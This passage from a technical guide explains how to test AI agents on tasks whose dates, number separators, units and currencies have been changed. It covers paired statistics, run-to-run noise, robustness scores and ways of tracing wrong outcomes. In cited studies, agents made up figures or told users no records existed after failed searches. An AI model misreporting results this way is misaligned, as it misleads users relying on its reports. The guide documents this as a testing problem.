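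The 66 tasks that pass in both formats and the 8 that fail in both tell the tester nothing about which format is harder. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 26. If neither format is harder, each of these tasks is as likely to pass only in one as only in the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that pass only in the base format, c the number that pass only in the changed format, and n = b + c. The exact test then gives

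p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. With 14 against 12, p is about 0.85, meaning that 26 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 85% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8, so the German formats could still cause a serious loss.

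Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in the base format and 70 in the changed one, with 10 tasks passing only in the base format and none only in the changed one. Ten fair coin tosses all land the same way in 2 out of 1,024 cases, so the paired test gives a p of about 0.002. Comparing the two percentages without pairing the tasks would give a p of about 0.10, and a tester might miss the effect. Pairing doesn't always help this much. If the same ten-point loss came from 24 tasks lost and 14 gained, the paired test would give a p of about 0.14.

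Both patterns occur in real data. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 158 school geometry problems, each written in three versions, using ordinary geometry, coordinates or vectors. The models answered single questions without tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25 problems only as ordinary geometry and not with vectors, and 4 with vectors but not as ordinary geometry (p about 0.0001). For Gemma 2 9B, an older open model, the counts were 11 and 10, which is no evidence that either form is harder for it.

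McNemar's test needs one pass-or-fail result for each task in each format. With five runs of each, the tester can count a task as passed if at least three runs succeed, but this hides a drop from five successes to three. A better method is to subtract each task's success rate in the original format from its rate in the changed format, so that this drop counts as −0.4. The average of these differences estimates the effect of the format, and the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Treating 100 tasks with five runs each as 500 independent tasks would make the result look more certain than it is, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

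*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, relies on a 2024 paper by Miller about error bars, paired comparisons and sample sizes for language models.

### Setting flips against the control

McNemar's test compares losses with gains, so it can't show whether the 26 flips (tasks whose result changed) are more than the agent would produce with no change to the tasks. The control is needed for that comparison.

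If an agent passes a task with probability p, two identical runs give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). For a task it solves 80% of the time, this is 32%. Across many such tasks, many results will therefore differ between runs even when nothing has changed.

A steady average score can hide test cases that pass in one run and fail in another. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration of GLM-5.1 five times. The scores averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of the 32 test cases, 15 passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Based on these figures, two of the runs would differ on 6 to 10 cases on average.

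Other agents' results hardly change between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks on a computer desktop five times each. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four of the runs, and on six tasks in none. On average, two of these runs differ on less than one task. Five flips in 50 tasks after a format change would therefore be a clear signal for this agent, but probably noise for the GLM-5.1 agent.

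In the worked example, if two sets of base runs differ on 25 tasks, the 26 flips after the format change are within normal variation between runs. If the base runs differ on only four, the German formats have changed which tasks the agent can do, even though the total barely moved. Some German pages may be easier for the agent and others harder, so the tasks that flipped are worth reading first.

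A control in the base format alone has a blind spot. Suppose the agent passes a task half the time in the base format and never in the changed one. Two base runs differ half the time, and so do a base run and a changed run, so the comparison with the control shows nothing. Repeating the changed format as well solves this. If the agent's chance of success is p in the base format and q in the changed one, then

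flips between formats − average flips within a format = (p − q)².

In this case, the flip rate averages 25% within a format and is 50% between formats, so the difference is 25 percentage points, or 0.5². Averaged over all tasks, this difference is zero only if the format has no effect on any task.

Published consistency scores can help a tester estimate how many flips to expect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over tasks. Subtracting the average from 1 and halving the result gives the share of tasks on which two runs with the same setup would differ. This estimate is slightly low when there are only five runs per task. A consistency of 0.7 means about 15 flips in 100 tasks. The study found low consistency in all the models it tested.

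### How many runs a verdict needs

Judging a single task, such as the coffee order, takes many more than five runs. In *AgentAssay*, a technical report on testing agents after an update, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. For 50 scenarios, that comes to 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run.

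Even that may be too few. About 100 runs are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80% if the tester already knows the 90% rate exactly. If the tester has to measure both rates, the usual formula gives about 215 runs in each format. Spreading the runs over many tasks takes fewer runs when the tester only wants to know whether a format hurts performance overall, since the paired differences add up across tasks.

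Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. This suits a format test, where a p-value of 0.85 with an interval from −12 to +8 points is inconclusive, not a pass. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

### A robustness score near the ceiling

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the best-known test of agents in altered formats, reports a ratio instead of paired results. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because earlier checks had found errors in them.

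For the τ-bench tasks, a program rewrote what the tools returned. It changed a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, ISO dates to American or compact formats, and "confirmed" to "CONFIRMED". It also renamed fields, such as flight_number to flightNumber, and wrapped each response in an extra layer of data. It renamed the tools' inputs too, and translated them back before the tool ran, much as the coffee shop wrapper does. For GAIA, the program changed number and date formats in the question and in the tools' output. It also changed capitalization and added stray words such as "Please" and "Thank you".

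The environment-robustness score is

R = min(accuracy after the changes / accuracy before the changes, 1).

Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. The researchers call this a ceiling effect and warn that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice. Rewording the instructions showed much clearer differences between the models.

The result is good evidence that recent agents can handle a few familiar changes at once. If any one change had seriously hurt performance, the score would have dropped, unless another change had offset it. But a tester can't conclude much more from the result, for several reasons.

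The score doesn't record gains. An agent that goes from 60% to 75% scores 1, the same as an agent whose accuracy doesn't change. Cutting the ratio off at 1 can also make random variation look like a loss. Suppose two agents both solve 20 of the 26 airline tasks in the base format, and the changes don't affect their underlying accuracy. By chance, one solves 19 after the changes and the other 21. They score 0.95 and 1, for an average of 0.975 rather than 1.

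The score also doesn't show when gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In the example with 100 tasks, 14 losses and 12 gains give a score of 78/80, or 0.975, the same as two losses and no gains. An agent that solved half the tasks in one format and only the other half in the second format would score a perfect 1.

The study changed dates, numbers, field names and response layouts together, so the score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it misread a date or because it couldn't find a field. The listed changes also leave out decimal commas, converted units and other currencies, which are the hardest formats. A changed date matters only in tasks whose outcome depends on a date, and the study doesn't report how many of the 26 tasks do.

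### Passing every version of a task

A stricter measure counts a task only if the agent solves it in every version. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, call this the Stability Pass Rate:

SPR = (number of tasks solved in all versions) / (number of tasks).

One study tested nine agents on 20 Android phone tasks and four variations of each. One variation translated the instructions into Chinese but left the apps in English, one reworded the English instructions, one used a dark theme, and one used a tablet held sideways. The two strongest agents each paired a commercial model, which planned the steps, with a smaller model that located the buttons.

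| Version | Average of nine agents | Agent with Gemini 3 Pro | Agent with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.4% | 35% | 40% |
| Chinese instructions | 18.9% | 35% | 15% |
| Reworded English | 20.0% | 25% | 35% |
| Dark theme | 19.4% | 35% | 30% |
| Tablet | 11.1% | 30% | 20% |
| All five versions | 2.8% | 15% | 5% |

Six of the nine agents had a Stability Pass Rate of zero. Gong and colleagues conclude that current agents are highly brittle and report near-zero success under variations, but success was near zero only when agents had to pass all five versions. On average, the agents did as well with Chinese instructions, reworded English or a dark theme as on the original tasks, and only the tablet clearly lowered their scores.

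An agent's Stability Pass Rate can't be higher than its success rate on the hardest version. One agent solved no tasks on the tablet, so its rate had to be zero however well it did in Chinese. Three others solved only one task each on the tablet, so their rates could be 5% at most. The tablet results therefore determine much of the final figure.

Chance also lowers the rate. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of solving the same version five times in a row. Gong and colleagues describe no repeated runs of the original version, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 35% to 15% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from the variations. A fair comparison would use the share of tasks that the agent solves every time in five runs of the original.

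With 20 tasks, each task is worth five percentage points. The largest loss under Chinese instructions was GPT-5.1's fall from 40% to 15%, or from eight tasks to three. Even if the agent lost five tasks and gained none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06. The drop may be real, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

### The same wrong answer in every version

Both measures so far use correct outcomes. A metamorphic test can instead check only whether the outcomes agree, but then an agent that makes the same mistake every time passes.

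Jawandhia and colleagues measured both in their geometry experiment. Agreement is the share of problems for which a model gave the same answer in all three forms, and correctness is the share it solved in all three:

| Model | Same answer in all three forms | Correct in all three forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.6% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 40.1% |

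A tester who looked only at agreement would choose GPT-5.2, even though GPT-OSS-20B solved far more problems in every form. A model that solves a problem in all three forms also gives the same answer each time, so the gap between the columns is the share of problems where the model gave the same wrong answer three times. GPT-5.2 did this on 56 of the 61 problems it got wrong in every form.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. In a follow-up experiment, the models first rewrote the coordinate and vector problems as ordinary geometry. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in all three forms on 91.8% of problems but gave the same answer in all three on only 74.1%, which is impossible if the two measures compare answers in the same way. People had reviewed many answers by hand and accepted equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5. If the agreement measure treated those as different,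 it would understate agreement, and the true gaps would be larger than those in the table. Claude's accuracy on the ordinary geometry problems also rose from 60% to 94%, even though these needed no rewriting, so something else must have changed between the experiments, possibly the scoring.

Both runs are more likely to reach the same wrong outcome in the coffee order, which has only a few wrong suppliers to choose from, than in Atta-Duncan's word problems. Where the correct outcome is known, the tester should count the tasks that were correct in both runs, only in the base run, only in the changed run, and in neither. The tester should then split the last group by whether the two wrong outcomes were the same.

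If a strong agent repeatedly gives the same outcome and it is marked wrong, the tester should also check the answer key. The fault may be in the checker, as with the Greek numbers, or in the task. If no correct outcome is available, the tester can report only agreement, and should not call it accuracy.

### Why language tests show larger losses

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* changed the formats its agents worked with, and they still scored near the maximum. Other agents lost many points when researchers translated their environment, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

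Part of the difference comes from the measure. On Monjur and colleagues' websites, Gemini's loss of 3.7 points in Bengali would be a robustness score of 0.96, which would also look like a ceiling effect. Larger losses would still stand out, such as GPT-6 Luna's in Urdu, which would score about 0.81.

The kind of change matters as well. The format changes left every word in English and used conventions common in English text. Nguyen and colleagues' agents also lost little when only the conversation changed language, and much more when everything did. The small average effect of Chinese instructions on phones fits this pattern, although those agents solved too few tasks for this to be strong evidence. The largest losses in Nguyen and colleagues' test were in retail tasks, whereas all 26 τ-bench tasks in the format test are airline tasks.

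Language tests also contain more faults than format tests. Caciolai and colleagues blamed translation for about a third of one agent's loss, whereas a program can change 14:00 to 2:00 PM and back without error. The tests also used different models. The biggest losses on the translated websites were mostly among small open models, while the format test included only commercial ones. The difference in models can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-6 Luna is commercial and lost between 9 and 16 points.

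None of these studies ran the same agents on the same tasks in all three versions (unchanged, with formats changed and with language changed), so we don't know how much each explanation contributes. The near-ceiling scores also don't show how well agents handle German number formats, pounds or zloty, because the format test didn't include them.

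## Tracing a wrong outcome to the convention that was misread

When an agent fails more tasks in the changed format than the control can explain, the tester still has to find out which convention it misread. The size of the error is often the quickest clue. A price a thousand times too small suggests that the agent misread a separator, and a weight 2.2046 times too large suggests that it took pounds for kilograms.

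### Error sizes and their causes

For amounts and weights, the tester divides the wrong value by the correct one and looks for a familiar ratio. For dates and times, the tester has to compare the two values directly.

| Wrong value compared with the correct one | Likely cause | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too small | 1.250 read as one and a quarter | Tonnes taken for kilograms |
| 100 times too large | 990,00 read as 99,000 | Cents taken for euros |
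| 10 times too large | 3,5 read as 35 | A slip in the calculation |
| 2.2046 times too large | Pounds taken for kilograms | An exchange rate near 2.2 |
| 60 times too large | Seconds taken for minutes | Minutes taken for hours |
| Too large by the test's exchange rate | Currency ignored | A unit factor of similar size |
| Day and month reversed | Wrong date order assumed | A spreadsheet swapped them earlier |
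| 12 hours too early | "PM" dropped | A time-zone difference |
| 100 years too early | Wrong century for a two-digit year | A typing error |

Misreading a separator makes a number wrong by a factor of 1,000 if three digits follow the mark, 100 if two do and 10 if one does.

Different mistakes with an exchange rate also make the result wrong by different factors. For C's price in zloty, at the test's rate of 4, skipping the conversion makes the result four times too large, multiplying instead of dividing makes it sixteen times too large, and dividing twice makes it four times too small.

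Different misreadings can make an answer wrong by the same or nearly the same factor. A factor of 10,000 could come from confusing yuan with ten thousand yuan, one of the unit changes that Shi and colleagues allow, or from misreading a separator in numbers grouped in fours. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui and colleagues, 2025) uses an exchange rate of about 1,149 South Korean won to the US dollar, so an agent that mistakes won for dollars is wrong by nearly the same factor as one that misreads a thousands separator.

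A second run can distinguish these causes. If the page shows 1250 instead of 1.250, an agent that misread the dot now gets the price right, while one that confused two units or currencies still fails. To confirm a currency error, the tester can change the exchange rate set for the test and check whether the error changes with it.

Comparing several values from one run also helps. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a small model that had to report three company figures in units of 10,000 yuan. The correct values were −19,368.16, 75,991.92 and 274,889.00, and the model gave −1,936.82, 7,599.19 and 27,494.20. Each is about a tenth of the correct value, so one misplaced decimal point explains almost the whole error. The third correct value is 9.998 times the model's, not 10, so that figure also contains a small separate mistake. A tester who accepted only exact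 ratios would have missed the pattern. This example comes from a single question, not an agent run.

### Four ways to end up with supplier A

In the coffee order, the wrong supplier already narrows the search. B delivers on time only if the agent swaps the day and month, and D's lot is large enough only if the agent overstates its weight. An order from A usually means that the agent got a price wrong, but it could be A's price or C's:

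| Error | A's price, as the agent understood it | C's price, as the agent understood it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.250 € read as 1.25 | 1.25 | 990 |
| C's 3,960 zloty taken for euros | 1,250 | 3,960 |
| C's zloty multiplied by 4 | 1,250 | 15,840 |
| C's $1,485 taken for US instead of Canadian dollars | 1,250 | 1,350 |

The checker therefore has to record the amount as well as the supplier. If the agent types the price into the order, the first error shows up as 1.25. The other three errors leave the amount correct at 1,250, because the agent misread C's price, not A's. To tell those three apart, the tester needs the prices that the agent compared, which it can get, for example, by having the agent list all four in euros before it orders. The base run should include the same instruction, since writing the prices down may change how the agent works.

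### Finding the first wrong value

A saved run contains the text the agent received, its messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The tester works out the correct value at each step and goes through the log until the two differ. Suppose the offers are in pounds, so that D's 30 kg appears as 66.14 lb and C's 45 kg as 99.21 lb:

| Step | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Reading | The agent notes D's weight as 66.14 kg |
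| Calculation | The agent writes "66.14 lb = 145.8 kg" |
| Tool argument | The agent chooses C but enters 45 in a field that expects pounds |
| Final report | The order is correct, but the agent tells the user that 45 lb of coffee will arrive |

The first two errors both lead to an order from D, and the tester can tell them apart only by reading the log. Everything after the first wrong value may follow from it, so the tester should count one error, not four. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of agents that do investment research, uses a similar rule. It has separate codes for a currency mistake during the calculation and a wrong unit in the displayed answer, but one defect can't receive both. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also labels the faulty passages within a run instead of relying on the final answer, and gives each passage one primary fault.

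Kim and Huang (2026) traced errors to individual tool calls in *FinRetrieval*. Their agents had to find 500 figures in a financial database. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on, got 46 wrong, and 29 of those errors came from requesting the wrong period. One question was about the financial year that ended in March 2023. The agent understood this, but its first wrong value was the tool argument "2023FY". The correct label was "2022FY", because the database names a financial year after the calendar year in which it starts. Kim and Huang blame the tool's documentation, which didn't explain the labels, and propose adding the explanation. They haven't tested whether it helps, and both work for the company that runs the database.

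The value may already be wrong when it reaches the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, checked 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or altered information. They traced 52 to the tools' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers around them. Their search began with discrepancies between documentation and software, so it was more likely to find such faults, and the counts don't show how often agents cause the error. The cases are still a reason to start by checking the text the agent received.

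An agent's own account is weaker evidence than its tool calls. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) includes in its list of model errors admitting a mistake and then continuing with the wrong value. If an agent writes "I should have used kilograms", the tester still has to check the number it entered next.

To confirm the cause, the tester can replay the run up to the suspect step, put in the correct value and let the agent continue. If it now orders from C, the original value caused the failure. The tester can also do the reverse and insert an altered value to see whether it causes a failure. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted correct intermediate results in an unexpected unit into models' reasoning, such as 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the change and recalculated, but across models accuracy fell by about 9%. The tests used single questions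 rather than agent runs, and many questions didn't state the unit of the answer, so some of the drop may reflect unclear questions.

### Errors that raise no message

When a German form stores 990.00 as 99,000 euros, the agent sees an ordinary confirmation instead of an error message.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how often agents treat a failed tool call as a problem with and without an error message. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and in most runs one tool call either gave an error message or returned a plausible wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with a message and 58.8% without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they caught a wrong value. The experiment changed numbers by 20% to 60%. Reading a weight in kilograms as pounds makes it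 55% too low, which is within that range.

Comparing final states would hardly have revealed the wrong values. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state as each other only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan explains that a wrong value the agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. A format test should therefore check the reply to the user even when the order is correct.

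*AgentCheck* (2026) found the same weakness. All five agents in its comparison did worst on faults that carried no error code, such as outdated or contradictory data. When asked for India's current population, three of them gave a 2011 census figure, although the tool's response included the year.

### Whether agents recover

After an agent notices a wrong value, it still has to correct it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied these later steps in *RITE*, using ten models and nine e-commerce workflows from a company's internal systems. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point, gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure, and then let it continue on its own. At each of the 167 points, every model faced the same error after the same history. An agent could normally recover the correct value by calling the same tool again.

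| | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Success with the correct value | 71.6% to 82.7% |
| Success after an obvious failure | 50.7% to 56.4% |
| Success after a silent wrong value | 27.7% to 40.3% |
| Silent wrong values noticed | 20.8% to 33.6% |

Agents that noticed the problem and called the tool again succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed it but didn't call the tool again. Some agents retrieved the correct value and then replaced it with their own assumption.

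Of the changes tested, moving a number into a neighbouring range is the most similar to misreading a quantity. Agents detected these changes more often than any other kind (34.2%) but succeeded in only 22.4% of cases. A language model classified about a third of the changed numbers as making no difference to the business decision. For example, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a limit of 60.

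Zhang and colleagues changed business data, not formats, so their rates don't apply directly to separators or units. Agents may also recover differently from format errors. If an agent misreads 1.250, calling the tool again returns the same 1.250, so to recover, the agent has to reconsider how it read the number.

### Interfaces that hide a misunderstanding

Sometimes the software misreads what the agent wrote. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent altered requests to commercial data services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by seniority and company size, and requires a range of 51 to 200 employees to be written as "51,200", which looks like a single number to an English reader. A search for vice presidents in this format returned 28,417 people. With "51-200" it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size limit, because the service had ignored the range.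 Writing "vice_president" instead of the service's code "vp" returned nobody, and neither mistake produced an error.

Whether a service reported a wrong value depended on how its rules were written down. When a rule was in the schema, the formal description of a tool's inputs that software can check automatically, wrong values triggered an error in all 111 cases. When only a sentence in the documentation explained the rule, 44 of 61 wrong values triggered no error.

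Twelve models used a search field whose description gave just one example of an accepted value, and all 88 attempts at the task failed. After Li and colleagues listed the accepted values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. In 11 of the 94 complete runs that ended with an empty result, agents tried another value, but they never found the right one. Agents told the user that no such records existed in 41% of those 94 runs and made up a figure in 12%.

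Li and colleagues detect ignored values by comparing three requests, which also works for the coffee shop. Suppose the page uses British formats and the agent wants offers up to 1,000 euros:

1. A search without a price limit returns all four suppliers.
2. A search with the limit "1000.00" returns B, C and D.
3. A search with "1.000,00" shows how the shop handles the German form.

If the third search returns all four suppliers, the shop ignored the limit. If it returns none, the shop may have read the limit as one euro. In that case, an agent that reports "no coffee available" is relying on a result that doesn't show whether coffee is available.

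### Mixed conventions

Some errors have no recognisable conversion factor because only part of the data is in the wrong unit. Suppose the user wants 100 kg of coffee in the warehouse after the next delivery. The stock tool returns 66.14, in pounds, and the offer tool returns 45 for C, in kilograms. An agent that adds the two gets 111.14 and reports that C's lot is enough, but the true total is 75 kg.

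Neither number looks wrong, since 66 is a normal stock level and 45 is a normal lot. The ratio of the wrong total to the correct one is 1.48, which doesn't match any entry in the table of error sizes. The difference between the totals is more useful because it is 36.14, exactly the gap between 66.14 and the 30 kg it stands for. The tester should therefore look for an input that would explain the whole difference.

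Four versions of this task show whether mixed units cause the failure. Both tools return kilograms in the first version and pounds in the second. In the third, one tool returns kilograms and the other returns pounds, and in the fourth the units are swapped. An agent that succeeds when both tools return pounds can convert units. If it fails only when the tools differ, it probably didn't notice the difference.

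A column of dates can also mix conventions. Suppose a company merges delivery lists from its British and American branches. If the merged column contains both 25/03/2027 and 03/25/2027, it must mix day-first and month-first dates. If no day is above 12, only a note of which branch supplied each row can show which order each date uses. When the tester sorts the agent's wrong dates by branch, they should all come from the same one.

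### Converting once

Mixed conventions also arise inside a system when two of its parts can both convert values. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, built software that collects published limits on how strongly dark matter can interact with ordinary matter. Physicists plot these limits in many forms, and one paper plotted the square of the quantity the repository needs. A language model read the curve and a program was supposed to take the square root, but sometimes both took it and sometimes neither did.

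Yuan and Ramanathan report errors of about 8 dex (one dex is a factor of ten) both for skipping the square root and for taking it twice. The two mistakes should produce errors that differ in size and direction. If the true value is 10⁻⁸, skipping the root gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is 8 dex too small, while taking it twice gives 10⁻⁴, which is 4 dex too large.

The solution was to have the model report only the plotted values and the name of the plotted quantity. A program then checks whether the values are plausible for that quantity and converts them using a reviewed list of conversions. If the model labels the values as squares but they are far too large to be squares, the program assumes they are already square roots and doesn't take the root again. With these rules, the error for that paper fell to 0.04 dex, or about 10%.

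For coffee, a similar check could require a price between 10 and 100 euros per kilogram. It would reject 1.25 euros for 40 kg and 99,000 euros for 45 kg. But it would accept D's lot with 66.14 pounds misread as kilograms, at 10.58 euros per kilogram, and C's 3,960 zloty misread as euros, at 88 euros per kilogram. A plausibility check is therefore good at catching separator errors but poor at catching a misread unit or currency.

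In the same study, an agent that read the papers and did its own conversions, often by writing code, successfully extracted 52.6% of the curves, compared with 20.9% for the fixed sequence of steps. Taking conversions away from a capable agent therefore isn't enough to make the whole system more accurate. The agent was also better at reading figures, so the comparison doesn't show which method converts better.

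### What the evidence supports

Few remedies have a direct test behind them, and none of the tests concerns amounts or dates in an agent's environment.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| List the accepted values in the schema | Strong for word lists, where failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89 |
| Use standard forms such as ISO dates | Indirect |
| Convert in code, once | One paper's error fell from about 8 dex to 0.04 |
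| State the locale or format | Small or mixed gains on single questions |
| Tell the agent to check each result | More noticing in one experiment, none in another |
| Put units in field names | None |
| Have the agent ask the user | None on whether it prevents wrong orders |

The indirect evidence for standard forms comes from a language field that Li and colleagues tested. Its description didn't list the accepted values, and full language names returned nothing, but every model entered standard codes such as "en" and "fr". Models probably know the ISO date form equally well, though none of these experiments compared it with a local one. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the platform that carried their requests, and their main result on accepted values comes from a single vendor's field.

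Stating the format has helped only a little where researchers tested it, as when Kaye put localisation rules in the prompt. Instructions to be careful have done no better. When Kraishan asked two models to check every tool result, they caught 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. Zhang and colleagues made three models judge each result in an extra step. The models noticed more errors and called tools again more often, but their success rates rose only slightly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

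Renaming a field from "weight" to "weight_kg" takes little work and removes an ambiguity, so it is reasonable to do it even though none of the experiments compares the two names. Asking the user is the only safe option when the page contains no evidence of the convention, but the models Shi and colleagues tested seldom asked or declined on their own. Training is another option, although the gains Monjur and colleagues achieved on translated websites weren't specific to wrong arguments.

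The tester should change one thing at a time and, after each remedy, rerun the base run, the changed run and the control, because a remedy can cause a new error elsewhere. If the order form starts accepting both 990.00 and 990,00, for instance, 1.250 becomes ambiguous. An instruction to ask about unclear dates may lead the agent to ask about clear ones too, so the tester should also rerun the version with evidence on the page. The reruns should use new prices, because an agent could enter the correct price for C by copying it from a tool description containing "for example 990,00".
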